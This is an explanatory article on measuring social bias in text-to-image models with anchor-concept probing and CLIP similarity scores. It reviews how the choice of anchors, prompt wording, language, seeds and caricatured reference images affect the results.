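# Measuring bias in text-to-image models with anchor concepts and reference images

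## What anchor-concept probing is and where it comes from

Anchor-concept probing tests what a text-to-image model (a program that turns a written description into a picture) associates with a concept such as "doctor", "smiling" or "person". An evaluator picks a few comparison labels, usually genders, ethnicities or countries, and has the model make a batch of pictures for each. The evaluator then measures which batch the pictures of the concept resemble most. Researchers mostly use the method to look for social stereotypes, but the same calculation works just as well for flowers and insects.

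Gray hair makes a simple case. Eschner, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models*, had Stable Diffusion 3, an image model from the company Stability AI, produce 50 images for "woman" and 50 for "man". They then had it produce images of "a person with gray hair", a description that leaves gender open, and placed every image on an axis running from "woman" to "man". The 100 reference images separated cleanly, women on one side and men on the other. All the gray-haired people fell on the men's side. (Strictly, an image's place on the axis depended on how well it matched the written phrases for woman and man, and the two sets of images showed that the axis worked. Other studies compare images with images directly.)

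ViBEx, the tool that Eschner and colleagues built for such probes, generates only five images per tested concept. If each image were equally likely to fall on either side, all five would fall on the same side one time in sixteen, so such a result is weak evidence on its own. But the reference images also support it, since the only people with gray hair in them were men.

### The working parts

A *prompt* is the text that a user gives the model. Models process prompts in different ways, and *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (Ghosh and Caliskan, 2023) outlines how Stable Diffusion does it. One component converts the prompt into numbers, another combines those numbers with random visual noise to form an image, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. A *random seed* fixes the randomness, so the model returns the same picture for a given prompt every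 time unless the seed changes.

A single picture of a doctor is almost no evidence of how a model depicts doctors. Evaluators need images from many seeds, and 50 per prompt has become a common sample size. Ghosh and Caliskan let the software pick a new seed for each query because ordinary users get random seeds too. As a result, nobody can regenerate their exact images, but they published the whole set for anyone to inspect.

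Comparing pictures pixel by pixel would be useless, because two photographs of the same person can differ in nearly every pixel. Evaluators instead use an *encoder*, a model that turns an image into a long list of numbers, its *embedding*. An embedding is a vector, so it has a direction, and images with similar content tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two directions agree:

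cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This score combines everything the encoder picks up, so a shared gray backdrop can raise it just as a shared face can.

The usual encoder is OpenAI's CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with a text. CLIP encodes images and sentences into the same space, so an evaluator can compare a picture with another picture or with a phrase. OpenAI's introduction to the model, *CLIP*, gives the example of sorting photographs of dogs and cats by checking whether each photograph is more likely to be paired with "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat". Anchor probing makes much the same comparison, but the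 image may show none of the concepts it is compared with.

### Four steps

The terms *anchor concept* and *test concept* come from Eschner and colleagues. Anchor concepts are classes, such as "woman" and "man", that an evaluator compares for systematic visual differences. A test concept is a concept, such as "gray hair", "doctor" or "smiling", that the evaluator suspects leans toward one of the anchors.

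1. Choose the anchor concepts and word a prompt for each.
2. Build a *reference set* for each anchor, meaning a batch of images that stands for it. The images may come from the model under test or from a collection of photographs.
3. Bring in the test concept, in one of two ways. In an *inverse query* the evaluator generates new images of it, as with the gray-haired people. In a *forward query* the evaluator only describes it in words and measures how well the existing anchor images match the description.
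4. Compare. For an inverse query, the *association score* is how much more similar the test images are to one anchor than to another.

Ghosh and Caliskan used this procedure before it had these names. Their test concept was "a front-facing photo of a person", and three of their anchors replaced "a person" with "a man", "a woman" and "a person of nonbinary gender". They compared each of the 50 "person" images with each of the 50 images for an anchor and averaged the 2,500 similarities. The average similarity to "person" was 0.64 for "man", 0.59 for "woman" and 0.41 for "person of nonbinary gender". The association score for man over woman is therefore 0.05, which is a modest gap. The gaps between the nonbinary anchor and the other two are larger, at 0.23 for "man" and 0.18 for "woman".

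### What counts as bias

Eschner and colleagues take their definition of bias from D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, who in *OpenBias* (2024) presented a pipeline for detecting biases that nobody had listed in advance. The definition starts from an *unmarked prompt*, one that names none of the classes of interest. "A picture of a doctor" is unmarked with respect to gender. A model is unbiased if, over many images, it depicts every class equally often, and biased if it favors one. With a set of classes C and an unmarked context t, an unbiased model satisfies

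P(c | t) = 1/|C| for every class c in C

which means one half each for two classes and one third each for three. In the vocabulary of anchor probing, the classes are the anchor concepts and the context is the test concept.

A uniform distribution is still a common baseline. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025), the bias score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the demographic mix in a model's images departs from a uniform one. A model that drew nurses in the gender ratio of real hospitals would still count as biased by this measure. Luccioni and colleagues, whose work Eschner and colleagues review, instead compare images of professions with US labor statistics. Mathematics doesn't determine which baseline to use, so researchers have to decide what a model's pictures of nurses ought to look like.

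Many regularities in a model's output harm nobody. If a model gives most of its men beards, a probe will detect the link between "man" and "beard" as readily as one between "man" and "doctor". Such a pairing is called *entanglement*. Eschner and colleagues reserve "bias" for imbalances that rest on a social harm, such as misrepresenting a group, and they leave that judgment to the person running the probe. That seems right, since a similarity score doesn't contain the information needed to make it.

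The definition is about frequencies, but a probe measures similarities, so an association score of 0.05 does not mean that men appear five percentage points more often.

### From reaction times to generated images

The method's central comparison comes from social psychology. *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the Implicit Association Test with a thought experiment. People find it easy to say "hello" to every male face or name and "goodbye" to every female one. When the rule is reversed for names only, so that "hello" goes with male faces and female names, they slow down or make mistakes because the rule conflicts with associations they already have.

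In the real test, people sorted words with two keys. They responded faster when flower names shared a key with pleasant words than when insect names did, and this difference in speed was the measure of association. The test was appealing because it might detect attitudes that people would not report. In one of the three experiments, White participants who described themselves as unprejudiced still sorted faster when White, rather than Black, shared a key with "pleasant".

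The result is always relative. The test can show that a person associates "pleasant" more readily with flowers than with insects, but not that the person likes flowers. Anchor probes inherited this limit, which is one reason the choice of anchors matters so much.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced the human participants with word embeddings and the reaction times with cosine similarities. Their Word Embedding Association Test reproduced a range of the human results from GloVe, a set of word embeddings that a purely statistical method derives from web text. Some of the associations were harmless, as with flowers and insects, and some were troubling, as with race. Others were, in their word, "veridical": they matched the actual distribution of men and women across careers. The core of the test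 is a short formula, in which w is the embedding of one item, say "office", and A and B are the embeddings of two groups of words, say male and female ones:

s(w, A, B) = [mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A] − [mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B]

A positive value means the item lies nearer to A. The full test computes this value for two contrasting groups of items, such as career words and family words, and takes the difference. To see whether chance could explain the result, the evaluator shuffles the items between the two groups many times and counts how often a random split gives a larger difference.

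Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, then replaced the words with photographs and kept the formula. Abstract concepts are hard to photograph, and an image search for "pleasantness" returned mostly cartoons and pictures of the word itself. They therefore used photographs of concrete things, such as a sunset for "pleasant" and a morgue for "unpleasant". For photographs of people or objects, they looked for plain backgrounds so that lighting or scenery would not influence the result. They tested two image encoders against 15 associations known from people and found significant matches for 8. They attribute most of the other results to small samples, in several cases fewer than ten pictures per group.

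Steed and Caliskan also warned that a positive result shows an association between the particular sets of images used, and that it extends to the abstract categories only if the images represent those categories well. This warning applies to every later probe.

Such results depend on the encoder. In *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning*, Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022) ran the image test on 11 encoders that had the same architecture and training images but different training tasks. They tested for 39 possible associations at a significance threshold of 0.01. An encoder trained to predict how far an image had been rotated showed none, while those trained to tell matching image pairs from non-matching ones showed between 8 and 12.

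In 2023, Wang, Liu and colleagues (in *T2IAT*) and Ghosh and Caliskan replaced the test's photographs with pictures from the text-to-image model itself. The formula barely changed, but researchers now used the encoder, which the earlier tests had examined, to measure associations in the image generator. They did so even though the earlier tests had found many associations in the encoders themselves.

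The approach is still in use. *I-CARE* (2026) studies unlearning, which means making a trained model lose a chosen concept. It applies the image association test to pictures generated before and after the removal to see whether other associations have also shifted.

### Why compare images instead of counting people

When bias is defined as unequal frequency, the obvious way to check for it is to generate a few hundred images of doctors and count the women and men. Wan, Subramonian and colleagues reviewed 36 papers for *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) and found that most took roughly this approach, classifying the people in the images by eye or with software and reporting how evenly the groups appear. A percentage is easy to understand and can be compared directly with the uniform standard. Counting is probably the better method when every image shows one clearly visible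 person.

Wang and colleagues point out that a picture may contain no discernible person, a blurred one, or several people from different groups. Wan and colleagues cite a finding that BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, fails at classifying gender in complicated pictures, such as those with several people. They also object in their survey that appearance alone does not determine anyone's gender, and that current classifiers fail to represent transgender people. The objection about appearance also applies to anchor probing, because a reference set for "woman" is a collection of appearances, usually generated by the model under test.

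The stronger reason to compare whole images is that many associations concern clothing, setting, color or mood rather than who is in the picture. Users of ViBEx, for example, noticed that bright colors were associated with "woman" and that "happy" was associated more with "man". Counting the men and women in the images would miss the first association, and would catch the second only if someone had thought to generate images of happy people.

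Objects are the extreme case, since there are no faces to count. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) tested five image models with prompts for cars, laptops, cups and five other everyday objects, with and without mention of a demographic group. The researchers generated 20 images per condition, 8,000 in all, and measured how far the images for each group diverged from those for the plain prompt. The divergence was smallest for middle-aged people (0.222) and White people (0.234) and largest for elderly people (0.302) and women (0.295). The default car or cup, drawn when the prompt specifies no owner, thus looks most like the version for someone middle-aged or White, though the differences between groups are not large.

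Several of the studies that Wan and colleagues review combine the two approaches. They label each generated image by the set of reference images it lies nearest to in CLIP's space, then count the labels. This again gives a percentage, but it forces every image into a class. An empty operating room generated for "doctor" would have to be labeled a woman or a man.

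## Choosing and wording the anchors

An evaluator must choose how many anchors to use, what kind of group each represents and how to word the prompts. Published studies differ widely on all three. Eschner and colleagues paired woman with man, Latino with Caucasian, and Germany with Nigeria. Ghosh and Caliskan used three genders, six continents and 27 countries, and combined places with genders in prompts such as "a front-facing photo of a man from Africa". They generated 50 images for each of 136 prompts, or 6,800 in total.

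### A forced choice

A probe whose only anchors are "Germany" and "Nigeria" can only measure which of those two countries a test concept is closer to. Suppose an evaluator tests "a wedding" and the model draws Indian weddings. The images won't closely resemble either reference set, but one set will almost certainly score slightly higher. The evaluator will then report a lean toward that country and miss the lean toward India, because India wasn't an anchor.

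Adding an anchor can change which anchor is nearest, even when the images being evaluated stay the same. Suppose the wedding images have an average similarity of 0.52 to the German set and 0.55 to the Nigerian set. Nigeria is the nearest anchor, with an association score of 0.03 over Germany. The evaluator then generates a reference set for India, and the same wedding images have an average similarity of 0.71 to it, so India becomes the nearest anchor.

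The gap between Nigeria and Germany is still 0.03, so a score that compares only two anchors survives the addition. A score that compares each anchor with the whole list does not. Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025), in *SCALEX*, use a score of the latter kind, subtracting the average over all anchors from each anchor's value. They have a good reason: a black-and-white picture is far from every anchor made of color pictures, and subtracting the average removes that shared distance. But the average depends on which anchors are on the list. They work with distances. With similarities, the same calculation gives these results for the wedding:

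| Anchor | Similarity | Relative to the average of two anchors | Relative to the average of three anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.52 | −0.015 | −0.073 |
| Nigeria | 0.55 | +0.015 | −0.043 |
| India | 0.71 | – | +0.117 |

Nigeria goes from above average to below average only because the list grew.

Scores near the middle are ambiguous. ViBEx colors each test concept on a scale between two anchor colors, with gray for an unbiased concept. A concept that fits both anchors well gets the same gray as one that fits neither. Evaluators can tell these cases apart by reporting the raw similarity to each anchor as well as the difference between the two.

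*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes an experiment in which a missing label affected the results. OpenAI's researchers had CLIP sort photographs of faces into 14 combinations of race and gender, three crime-related categories and four non-human ones. The list had no label for children, so CLIP assigned their faces to the next-best label. In one of the age groups under 20, it put 35.0% of the faces in a crime-related or non-human category. When the researchers added the label "child", that share fell to 4.3%. In another young group it fell from 29.5% to 14.7%, while among adults it changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), which reports the same experiment, warns that any developer can define a class and get some result for it.

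A longer list makes such gaps less likely, but Ghosh and Caliskan's 27-country probe still can't detect a 28th country, just as the two-country probe can't detect India. More anchors also mean more comparisons. Twenty-seven countries form 351 pairs, and a few will differ noticeably by chance. Looking through the test images before settling on the list is a simple precaution, since the saris in the wedding images would be easy to notice and would suggest adding India.

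### What an anchor stands for

"Germany" can mean a place or its people. Eschner and colleagues used the prompt "picture taken in Germany", which allows buildings and landscapes. Ghosh and Caliskan used "a front-facing photo of a person from Germany", which produces close-up faces. People using ViBEx found that greenery and classic architecture leaned toward Germany, and a set of close-up faces would hardly have shown either. Both prompts are reasonable anchors for a country, but they measure different things, so two studies that use them could get different results without contradicting each other.

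An anchor that names a continent may represent some of its countries better than others. Ghosh and Caliskan found that generated images of "a person from Oceania" looked much more like people from Australia and New Zealand than like people from Papua New Guinea. An evaluator who uses "Oceania" as an anchor therefore mostly measures resemblance to Australians and New Zealanders.

Continents and countries don't belong on the same list. If "Asia" and "Japan" are both anchors, they both match many of the same images, and a strongly Japanese test concept may appear split between them. Duplicates cause the same problem. *SoS* (Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher, 2026) started from 176 terms for cultural identities and reduced them to 171, partly because the list had separate entries for "Nepali" and "Nepalese".

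Ghosh and Caliskan wrote "a person from Asia" rather than "an Asian person" because the latter might confuse an ethnicity with a continent. An American of Korean descent may be an Asian person without being from Asia, and a person from Africa may be white. Neither phrase is correct in general, so the evaluator has to pick the one that names the group the claim is about.

### When the words misfire

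Eschner and colleagues wanted an anchor to match the label "white" in FairFace, a collection of face photographs labeled by race, gender and age. When the prompt used "white", Stable Diffusion 3 generated people wearing white face paint, so they switched to "Caucasian". That removed the paint, but "Caucasian" is a more formal word, and photographs captioned with it may not be typical of photographs of white people.

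The encoder can go wrong in the same way. When Eschner and colleagues compared their images of women and men, none of whom were Black, with the phrase "picture that shows a black person", a dark silhouette scored highest. Users of ViBEx also found that Stable Diffusion 3 drew children when they wrote "young" to mean young adults. An evaluator who chose "young" and "old" as anchors could therefore end up comparing children with older people.

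The anchor "A person of nonbinary gender" is harder to fix. Every gender anchor represents gender through appearance, but a nonbinary person can look like anyone, so this reference set will show whatever look the model has linked to the word. Ghosh and Caliskan declined to classify the gender of the people in their images, to avoid misgendering anyone based on looks. The low similarity they found between the nonbinary anchor and "person" is good evidence that Stable Diffusion gives people a distinctive appearance when the prompt calls them nonbinary. It can't show how many people in the "person" images are nonbinary, since nobody could tell that from a picture.

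Some of the gap may come from the nonbinary prompt's longer phrase, which keeps the word "person" and adds three words, while "man" and "woman" each replace "person". An evaluator could test this with "a person of male gender" and "a person of female gender". If those were also much less similar to "person" than "man" and "woman" were, the longer phrase would be partly responsible.

If one anchor's prompt has words that the other's lacks, those words may bring associations of their own, even when they seem neutral. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) describes a program that searches for prompts about occupations that push the resulting images toward one gender. The program succeeded mainly by adding male-leaning words that the ordinary prompts did not contain, rather than by using the ones already there more often.

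Bad grammar seems to do less harm, though the evidence comes from too few prompt pairs to be conclusive. In what they call exploratory tests, Eschner and colleagues compared "picture that shows a person that shows a nurse" with "picture that shows a nurse", along with a few similar pairs. Stable Diffusion 3 drew the same content for both versions, sometimes at lower quality. CLIP's similarity scores followed much the same pattern, but with less separation between the anchors.

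### Do synonyms give the same result?

If two phrases mean the same thing, a probe ought to give the same result for both. Zeng and colleagues tested this for gender. They took ten professions and ten scenes for each, such as a chef preparing sushi, and added gender words to make a female and a male version of every scene. They then measured which version was closer to the unmarked one:

Δ = d(female, unmarked) − d(male, unmarked)

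Here d is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so a positive Δ means that the default is closer to the male version. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model, pilots scored 0.0470 and teachers −0.0003. The vectors came from a middle layer of the image generator, not from an encoder applied to finished pictures. Professions with a higher Δ generally had fewer women in their unmarked images, so Δ is related to what the finished pictures show, but this is still indirect evidence about probes that use finished images.

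Zeng and colleagues began with the words "female" and "male", then repeated the measurement with five other wordings and calculated how closely each reproduced the original pattern across professions. They did the same for Stable Diffusion XL, a later model.

| Wording | Correlation with "female/male", Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Correlation with "female/male", Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| woman / man | 0.92 | at least 0.96 |
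| a doctor who is a woman / man | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| she / he is a doctor | 0.84 | at least 0.96 |
| Sarah / John, a doctor | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Ms. / Mr. and a surname | 0.72 | 0.50 |

In the older model, only honorifics are a clearly weaker match for the original wording. Zeng and colleagues also describe first names as a weaker match, but names scored 0.85, as well as pronouns did. In the later model, both names and honorifics agree much less with the original wording. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this is because a name also implies an age and a region, and "Ms." and "Mr." are weak signs of gender in the captions that models learn from. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why "a doctor who is a woman" fell to 0.66, since that phrase adds no information. Apparently even an exact synonym can work in one model and fail in another.

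Two wordings can also disagree even when their scores are highly correlated. Suppose a new wording raised every profession's Δ by 0.01. The new scores would correlate perfectly with the old ones, but teachers would go from balanced to leaning male, by slightly more than scientists did under the old wording (0.0088). Evaluators should therefore compare the size and sign of the scores as well as their correlation.

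The unmarked prompts need checking too. ChatGPT wrote the 100 scenes, and at least four contain a gendered pronoun, including a lawyer "at his desk" and a teacher with "her students". Four scenes in 100 are unlikely to change the overall pattern, but each profession has only ten, so even one could affect the result for that profession.

There is less detail on newer models. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* includes a rewording test on GPT Image-1, Flux.2 Pro and Qwen Image, using pictures of cars and sofas, and concludes that the biases it found were not due only to the original wording. However, the size and even the direction of the change from rewording varied between models, so a paraphrase test on one model is weak evidence about another.

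Some image models use a large language model to process the prompt, and the developer adds standing instructions, called a system prompt, to what the user types. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* examined the text that one such language model, Gemma 2, produced under the default system prompts of image generators. It found that these instructions can introduce demographic assumptions, which may then carry over into the images. Carefully matching two anchor prompts does not prevent this, so an evaluator should record the system prompt where it is accessible.

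### The language of the prompt

Translation changes a prompt's wording more than other kinds of paraphrase do. Holtermann and colleagues wrote 1,539 English prompts that combined 171 cultural identities with "person", "woman" or "man" in three short templates. Native speakers translated them into 13 other languages, and seven models generated an image for each prompt. The study tested whether a picture of "a German person", requested in Finnish, would look more like other pictures of Germans or more like other pictures requested in Finnish.

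Their score is itself an anchor probe, with the identity and the language as its two anchors:

SoS = cos(image, average image for the identity) − cos(image, average image for the language)

The "average image" is an average of embeddings. An identity's average covers all images of that identity across languages, and a language's average covers all images requested in that language across identities. SoS stands for "surface over semantics", and a negative score means that the language outweighed the meaning.

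Six of the seven models had a negative average, from −0.007 for Kandinsky 3 to −0.048 for Stable Diffusion XL. The exception was AltDiffusion, a multilingual model, at 0.05. Holtermann and colleagues also report that every model except AltDiffusion had a strong language effect in at least two languages. "Strong" here means roughly the lowest quarter of all combinations of model and language, so some combinations would count as strong even if every effect were small. In a check on 450 images, the score agreed with the majority view of three human raters in 74% of cases.

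Finnish prompts often produced snowy forests, and in one version of Stable Diffusion more than 68% of the images requested in Finnish contained trees. Even AltDiffusion put saris in more than 16% of its images for Hindi prompts, although only one of the 171 identities was "Indian".

If an evaluator writes the German anchor in German and the Nigerian anchor in English, part of the measured difference will come from the languages. Using one language for all anchors avoids this, but the choice of language can still affect the results. An evaluator who wants to generalize beyond that language therefore has to repeat the probe in others.

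The study also compared its three English templates ("A photo of a…", "A…" and "A photorealistic image of a…") and their translations. Scores from different templates correlated at 0.88 to 0.90. However, only the opening of the prompt changed and the word for the identity stayed the same, so this was an easier test than the one in *SCALEX*. Scores for the same identity and language still differed by about 0.025 on average between templates, which is half the largest average score for any model. Some of that difference is probably chance, because each prompt had only one image. Averages over hundreds of prompts can be steady even if scores for individual identities vary.

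### What the critics of seed words found

Researchers who tested word embeddings debated the choice of anchors years earlier. Their anchors were lists of "seed words", such as "he", "man" and "son" for male. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) showed that the choice of seeds can easily determine the result. The Word Embedding Association Test rated "door" as more male than "curtain" when the anchors were "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both results were highly significant. Mismatched anchors could give even less plausible results, such as "bowtie" being rated more female than "corsage" when the anchors were "girly" and "masculine".

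Part of the trouble was arithmetic. The test reports an effect size, which is the difference between two groups of items divided by the standard deviation of all their scores. Suppose that each group has only one item, with scores s₁ and s₂. The standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them, so

effect size = (s₁ − s₂) / (|s₁ − s₂| / 2) = ±2

and 2 is the largest possible value. "Door" and "curtain" get the maximum effect size however small the real difference is. An image probe has the same defect if the evaluator averages all the pictures of a doctor into one embedding and all the pictures of a nurse into another before calculating the effect size. Keeping the 50 scores for each concept separate avoids it.

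Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved that the test can find an association where none exists if one seed word is more common than the other. In the embeddings they studied, the length of a word's vector depends on how often the word occurs, and cosine similarity divides by that length. Two seeds with the same relation to "door" can therefore get different cosines. The proof applies only to particular kinds of word embeddings, not to image embeddings. But the reversal of "door" and "curtain" should worry anyone running an image probe, because the same thing could happen with "man" and "male person".

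In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 seed lists from 18 highly cited papers. Seven of the papers had reused lists from earlier work on bias. Some lists contained the stereotype they were supposed to detect: one for domestic work included "mom", and one for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled". Antoniak and Mimno also used book reviews to compare several published lists of female words with a set of unpleasant words. The lists gave similar results for romance novels, but for history and biography the result depended heavily on which list was used.

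Most of this also applies to images. An anchor such as "poor neighborhood" could easily build in the stereotype an evaluator is looking for. Evaluators also commonly borrow material for their anchors. Eschner and colleagues took their scenarios from an earlier study, and Holtermann and colleagues took their identities from an existing dataset. Anchors are also often too alike to separate easily. Antoniak and Mimno found that a list of "Black" surnames and a list of "white" surnames both contained "Harris" and "Robinson", and the two lists were only 0.05 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Reference sets for Germany and Austria might be almost as hard to separate. Antoniak and Mimno's concern about the effect of pairing each male word with a particular female word doesn't apply, because image probes usually compare every test image with every anchor image, without pairing the anchors.

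### Checks on the anchors

The simplest safeguard is to word each anchor in several ways and report each result before averaging. An average can hide a reversal like the one with "door", and if the lean changes direction between "woman" and "female person", there is no stable finding to report. The paraphrases should vary the anchor word, not just the opening of the sentence. When a prompt mentions both groups, their order may also matter, so *Aligned but Stereotypical?* uses each of five gender templates twice, once with the male option first and once with the female.

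Within each paraphrase, the anchors should differ only in the group they name. For example, "a photo of a person from Germany" matches "a photo of a person from Nigeria" but not "a photo of a Nigerian". If a group has no common single noun, the evaluator can expand the other anchors to match, for example to "a person of male gender".

A placebo anchor shows how large a score can be when the concepts compared have no visible difference. One option is to generate the same anchor twice with different seeds. If the "person" images are 0.04 closer to one batch of men than to another, a gap of 0.05 between men and women means little. Another option is to add a phrase with no visible meaning, such as "a person born on a Tuesday". This is a fair comparison for "a person of nonbinary gender", because both prompts add several words to "person". Antoniak and Mimno similarly generated random lists of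 seed words to compare with the published ones.

Finally, the evaluator should give a reason for every anchor and for obvious omissions. Ghosh and Caliskan do this better than most. They took the five most populous countries on each continent and explained the exceptions. They used only three countries for Oceania and three for North America, because these cover over 91% and over 85% of the population respectively, and they added a sixth for Asia because it has most of the world's people. Stating the rule also lets readers catch mistakes. The African countries on the list are Ethiopia, Nigeria, Ghana, Egypt and South Africa, but it omits the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Tanzania, which both have more people than Ghana or South Africa.

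## Generating the reference images and checking what they show

Once the anchors have names and prompts, the evaluator must generate images for them. The probe's results for "Germany" or "woman" depend on these images, so it matters how the model made them and what they show.

### How many images, and from which seeds

The usual 50 images per anchor is a convention. Eschner and colleagues chose that number because an earlier study had used it and because their software could score 100 images in about a second and a half. Ghosh and Caliskan also followed earlier work. Two sets of 50 produce 2,500 comparisons, but that number means little because the sample is only 100 images, each used in 50 comparisons.

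Suppose the images for an anchor vary in how well they match a fixed set of test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error of the anchor's average match (the typical error due to chance) is then 0.1/√n for n images. The gap between two anchors' averages has a standard error √2 times as large.

| Images per anchor | Standard error of one average | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
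| 5 | 0.045 | 0.063 |
| 15 | 0.026 | 0.037 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 0.020 |

A gap of 0.05, like the one Ghosh and Caliskan found between "man" and "woman", would be two and a half standard errors with 50 images and less than one standard error with five images. The true standard deviation will vary between probes, but an evaluator can estimate it from the images and then decide how many to generate.

Fixed seeds allow a fairer comparison than random ones if every anchor uses the same list of seeds. In *Culture in Action*, Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka (2025) gave the i-th image of every prompt the seed 42 + i, so the third picture of a wedding in Italy started from the same visual noise as the third picture of a wedding in Nepal. They made ten images per prompt with each of three open models, but only one with each of three commercial models because of the cost.

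The remaining settings should be the same for all anchors and test concepts. The guidance scale, which controls how strictly the image follows the prompt, is probably the most important, because high values tend to make the images for a prompt more alike. The model version and the date matter too, because companies update commercial systems without renaming them.

### What the framing words control

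The prompt "a woman" doesn't specify whether the image should be a photograph, a painting or a cartoon. Eschner and colleagues asked for a "picture that shows a woman" and a "picture that shows a man", and most of the painted pictures they got were of women. A test concept that the model often renders as a painting, such as "a fairy tale", could then appear closer to "woman" just because the images are painted. Asking for a photo would probably have prevented this.

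Framing words also affect how much of a person is visible. In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) were interested in clothing, so they asked for full-body images instead of the close-up faces that Ghosh and Caliskan used.

Prompts with the same framing words can still produce differently framed images. Every prompt in Ghosh and Caliskan's study said "front-facing photo", but Stable Diffusion mostly produced headshots for American and European women. For Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women, it produced pictures that showed and accentuated the breasts and hips. The sets for "woman from the UK" and "woman from Venezuela" therefore differ in how much of the body is visible, and a full-length test image might match the Venezuelan set for that reason alone. One expert who used ViBEx noticed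 a milder difference, with more varied framing and body types in the images of men than in those of women. An evaluator can find such differences in a few minutes by counting the headshots and full-length pictures in each set, and can crop every image to the face if only faces matter.

### When the reference set is a caricature

The main difficulty with generated references is that they show how the model depicts a group. In the images that Eschner and colleagues generated for "picture taken in Nigeria", some people wore traditional clothing, while nobody in the German images did. An expert also noticed that sand-colored tones leaned toward Nigeria. If the model draws a Nigerian software engineer in a plain shirt at a desk, the image may well be closer to the German references, because it contains nothing that the model usually puts into a picture of Nigeria.

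Ghosh and colleagues studied how persistent such features are. They define *exoticism* as exaggerating particular features of a culture, often at the expense of accuracy, and expected it to persist when the prompt gives other details. They had Stable Diffusion XL draw people from 13 countries in the "Global South" and from the USA, the UK and Australia. The people were cooking, hiking, buying groceries, taking a flight, playing sports, or simply at home or at work.

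They also generated baseline images for each country from a prompt with no activity, such as "person from Egypt". They used CLIP to measure the average cosine similarity between the baseline images and the images for each activity. A high score means that adding the activity changed the picture little. The average was 0.40 for the three richer countries and 0.74 for the other 13. The table shows the averages over all activities for five of the countries.

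| Country | Hiking | At home | At work | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| UK | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Colombia | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Egypt | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Papua New Guinea | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The pictures explain much of the difference. Americans wore aprons to cook and polo shirts to play golf. Egyptians wore pharaohs' striped headcloths in the kitchen and on airplanes, Mexicans played soccer in sombreros, and people from Papua New Guinea were shirtless with painted faces even at work.

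The exact scores deserve some caution. The main text gives 25 images per prompt, but the appendix describes running each prompt twice, and the paper reports the score for American hikers as both 0.37 and 0.47. The low American scores may also have another cause. If the baseline images of Americans barely resemble each other, they can't closely resemble images of American hikers, whatever the hikers are wearing. Comparing each country's baseline images with one another would show how much of the gap comes from this variation. Still, the difference of 0.34 between the two groups of countries is large, and neither problem easily explains the sombreros.

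Persistent costumes don't have to match known stereotypes. Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024) tested for such matches directly in *ViSAGe*, starting from an existing list of nationality stereotypes with 1,994 different attributes. Three annotators judged whether each attribute could appear in a picture, and the researchers kept the 385 that all three agreed could, such as "sombrero" but not "kind". They then used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 15 images for each of 135 nationalities. Annotators saw each image with a set of attributes, half of them stereotypes about that nationality and half chosen at random from the other attributes, and marked the ones they could see in the image.

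About half of the images of Bangladeshis looked "poor" to the annotators. On average, the stereotyped attributes were three times as likely to appear as the random ones. The ratio was 27 for Nigerians, and it was undefined for Swedes and Danes because annotators saw none of the random attributes in their images. The undefined ratios show a weakness of the measure. The visible attributes include "elephant" and "champagne", which rarely appear in a picture of any person, so the ratio can be high even when stereotyped attributes are uncommon. The stereotypes also include "dark skin" for Sudanese people, which is accurate for most of them, so the factor of three partly reflects accurate depiction as well as caricature.

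Jha and colleagues' second experiment is effectively an anchor probe. For each nationality, they compared images from a plain prompt with images from prompts that added either a stereotyped attribute or a different one. Measured with CLIP embeddings, the plain images were closer to the stereotyped ones for 121 of the 135 nationalities, where chance would give about 68. The count ignores the size of each gap, and an unexpected attribute might move an image further from the default for any nationality. But in one striking example, images of "a Bangladeshi person" looked much like those of both "a poor Bangladeshi person" and "a rich Bangladeshi person", while the Swiss equivalents looked clearly different from one another.

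This makes a caricatured anchor hard to fix by adding words to the prompt. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for Indigenous Americans wearing caps, they still got feathered headgear.

Even if the reference images are caricatures, they can still support true statements about the model. For example, "these images resemble what Stable Diffusion draws for 'Nigeria'" describes Stable Diffusion's associations, but shortening it to "these images look Nigerian" is misleading. To check whether the caricature affects the result, the evaluator can generate a second set for each anchor in a mundane situation, such as "a person from Nigeria working in an office". If a test concept leans toward Nigeria only with the first set, the costumes and scenery in that set are probably the reason.

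### Unequal variety

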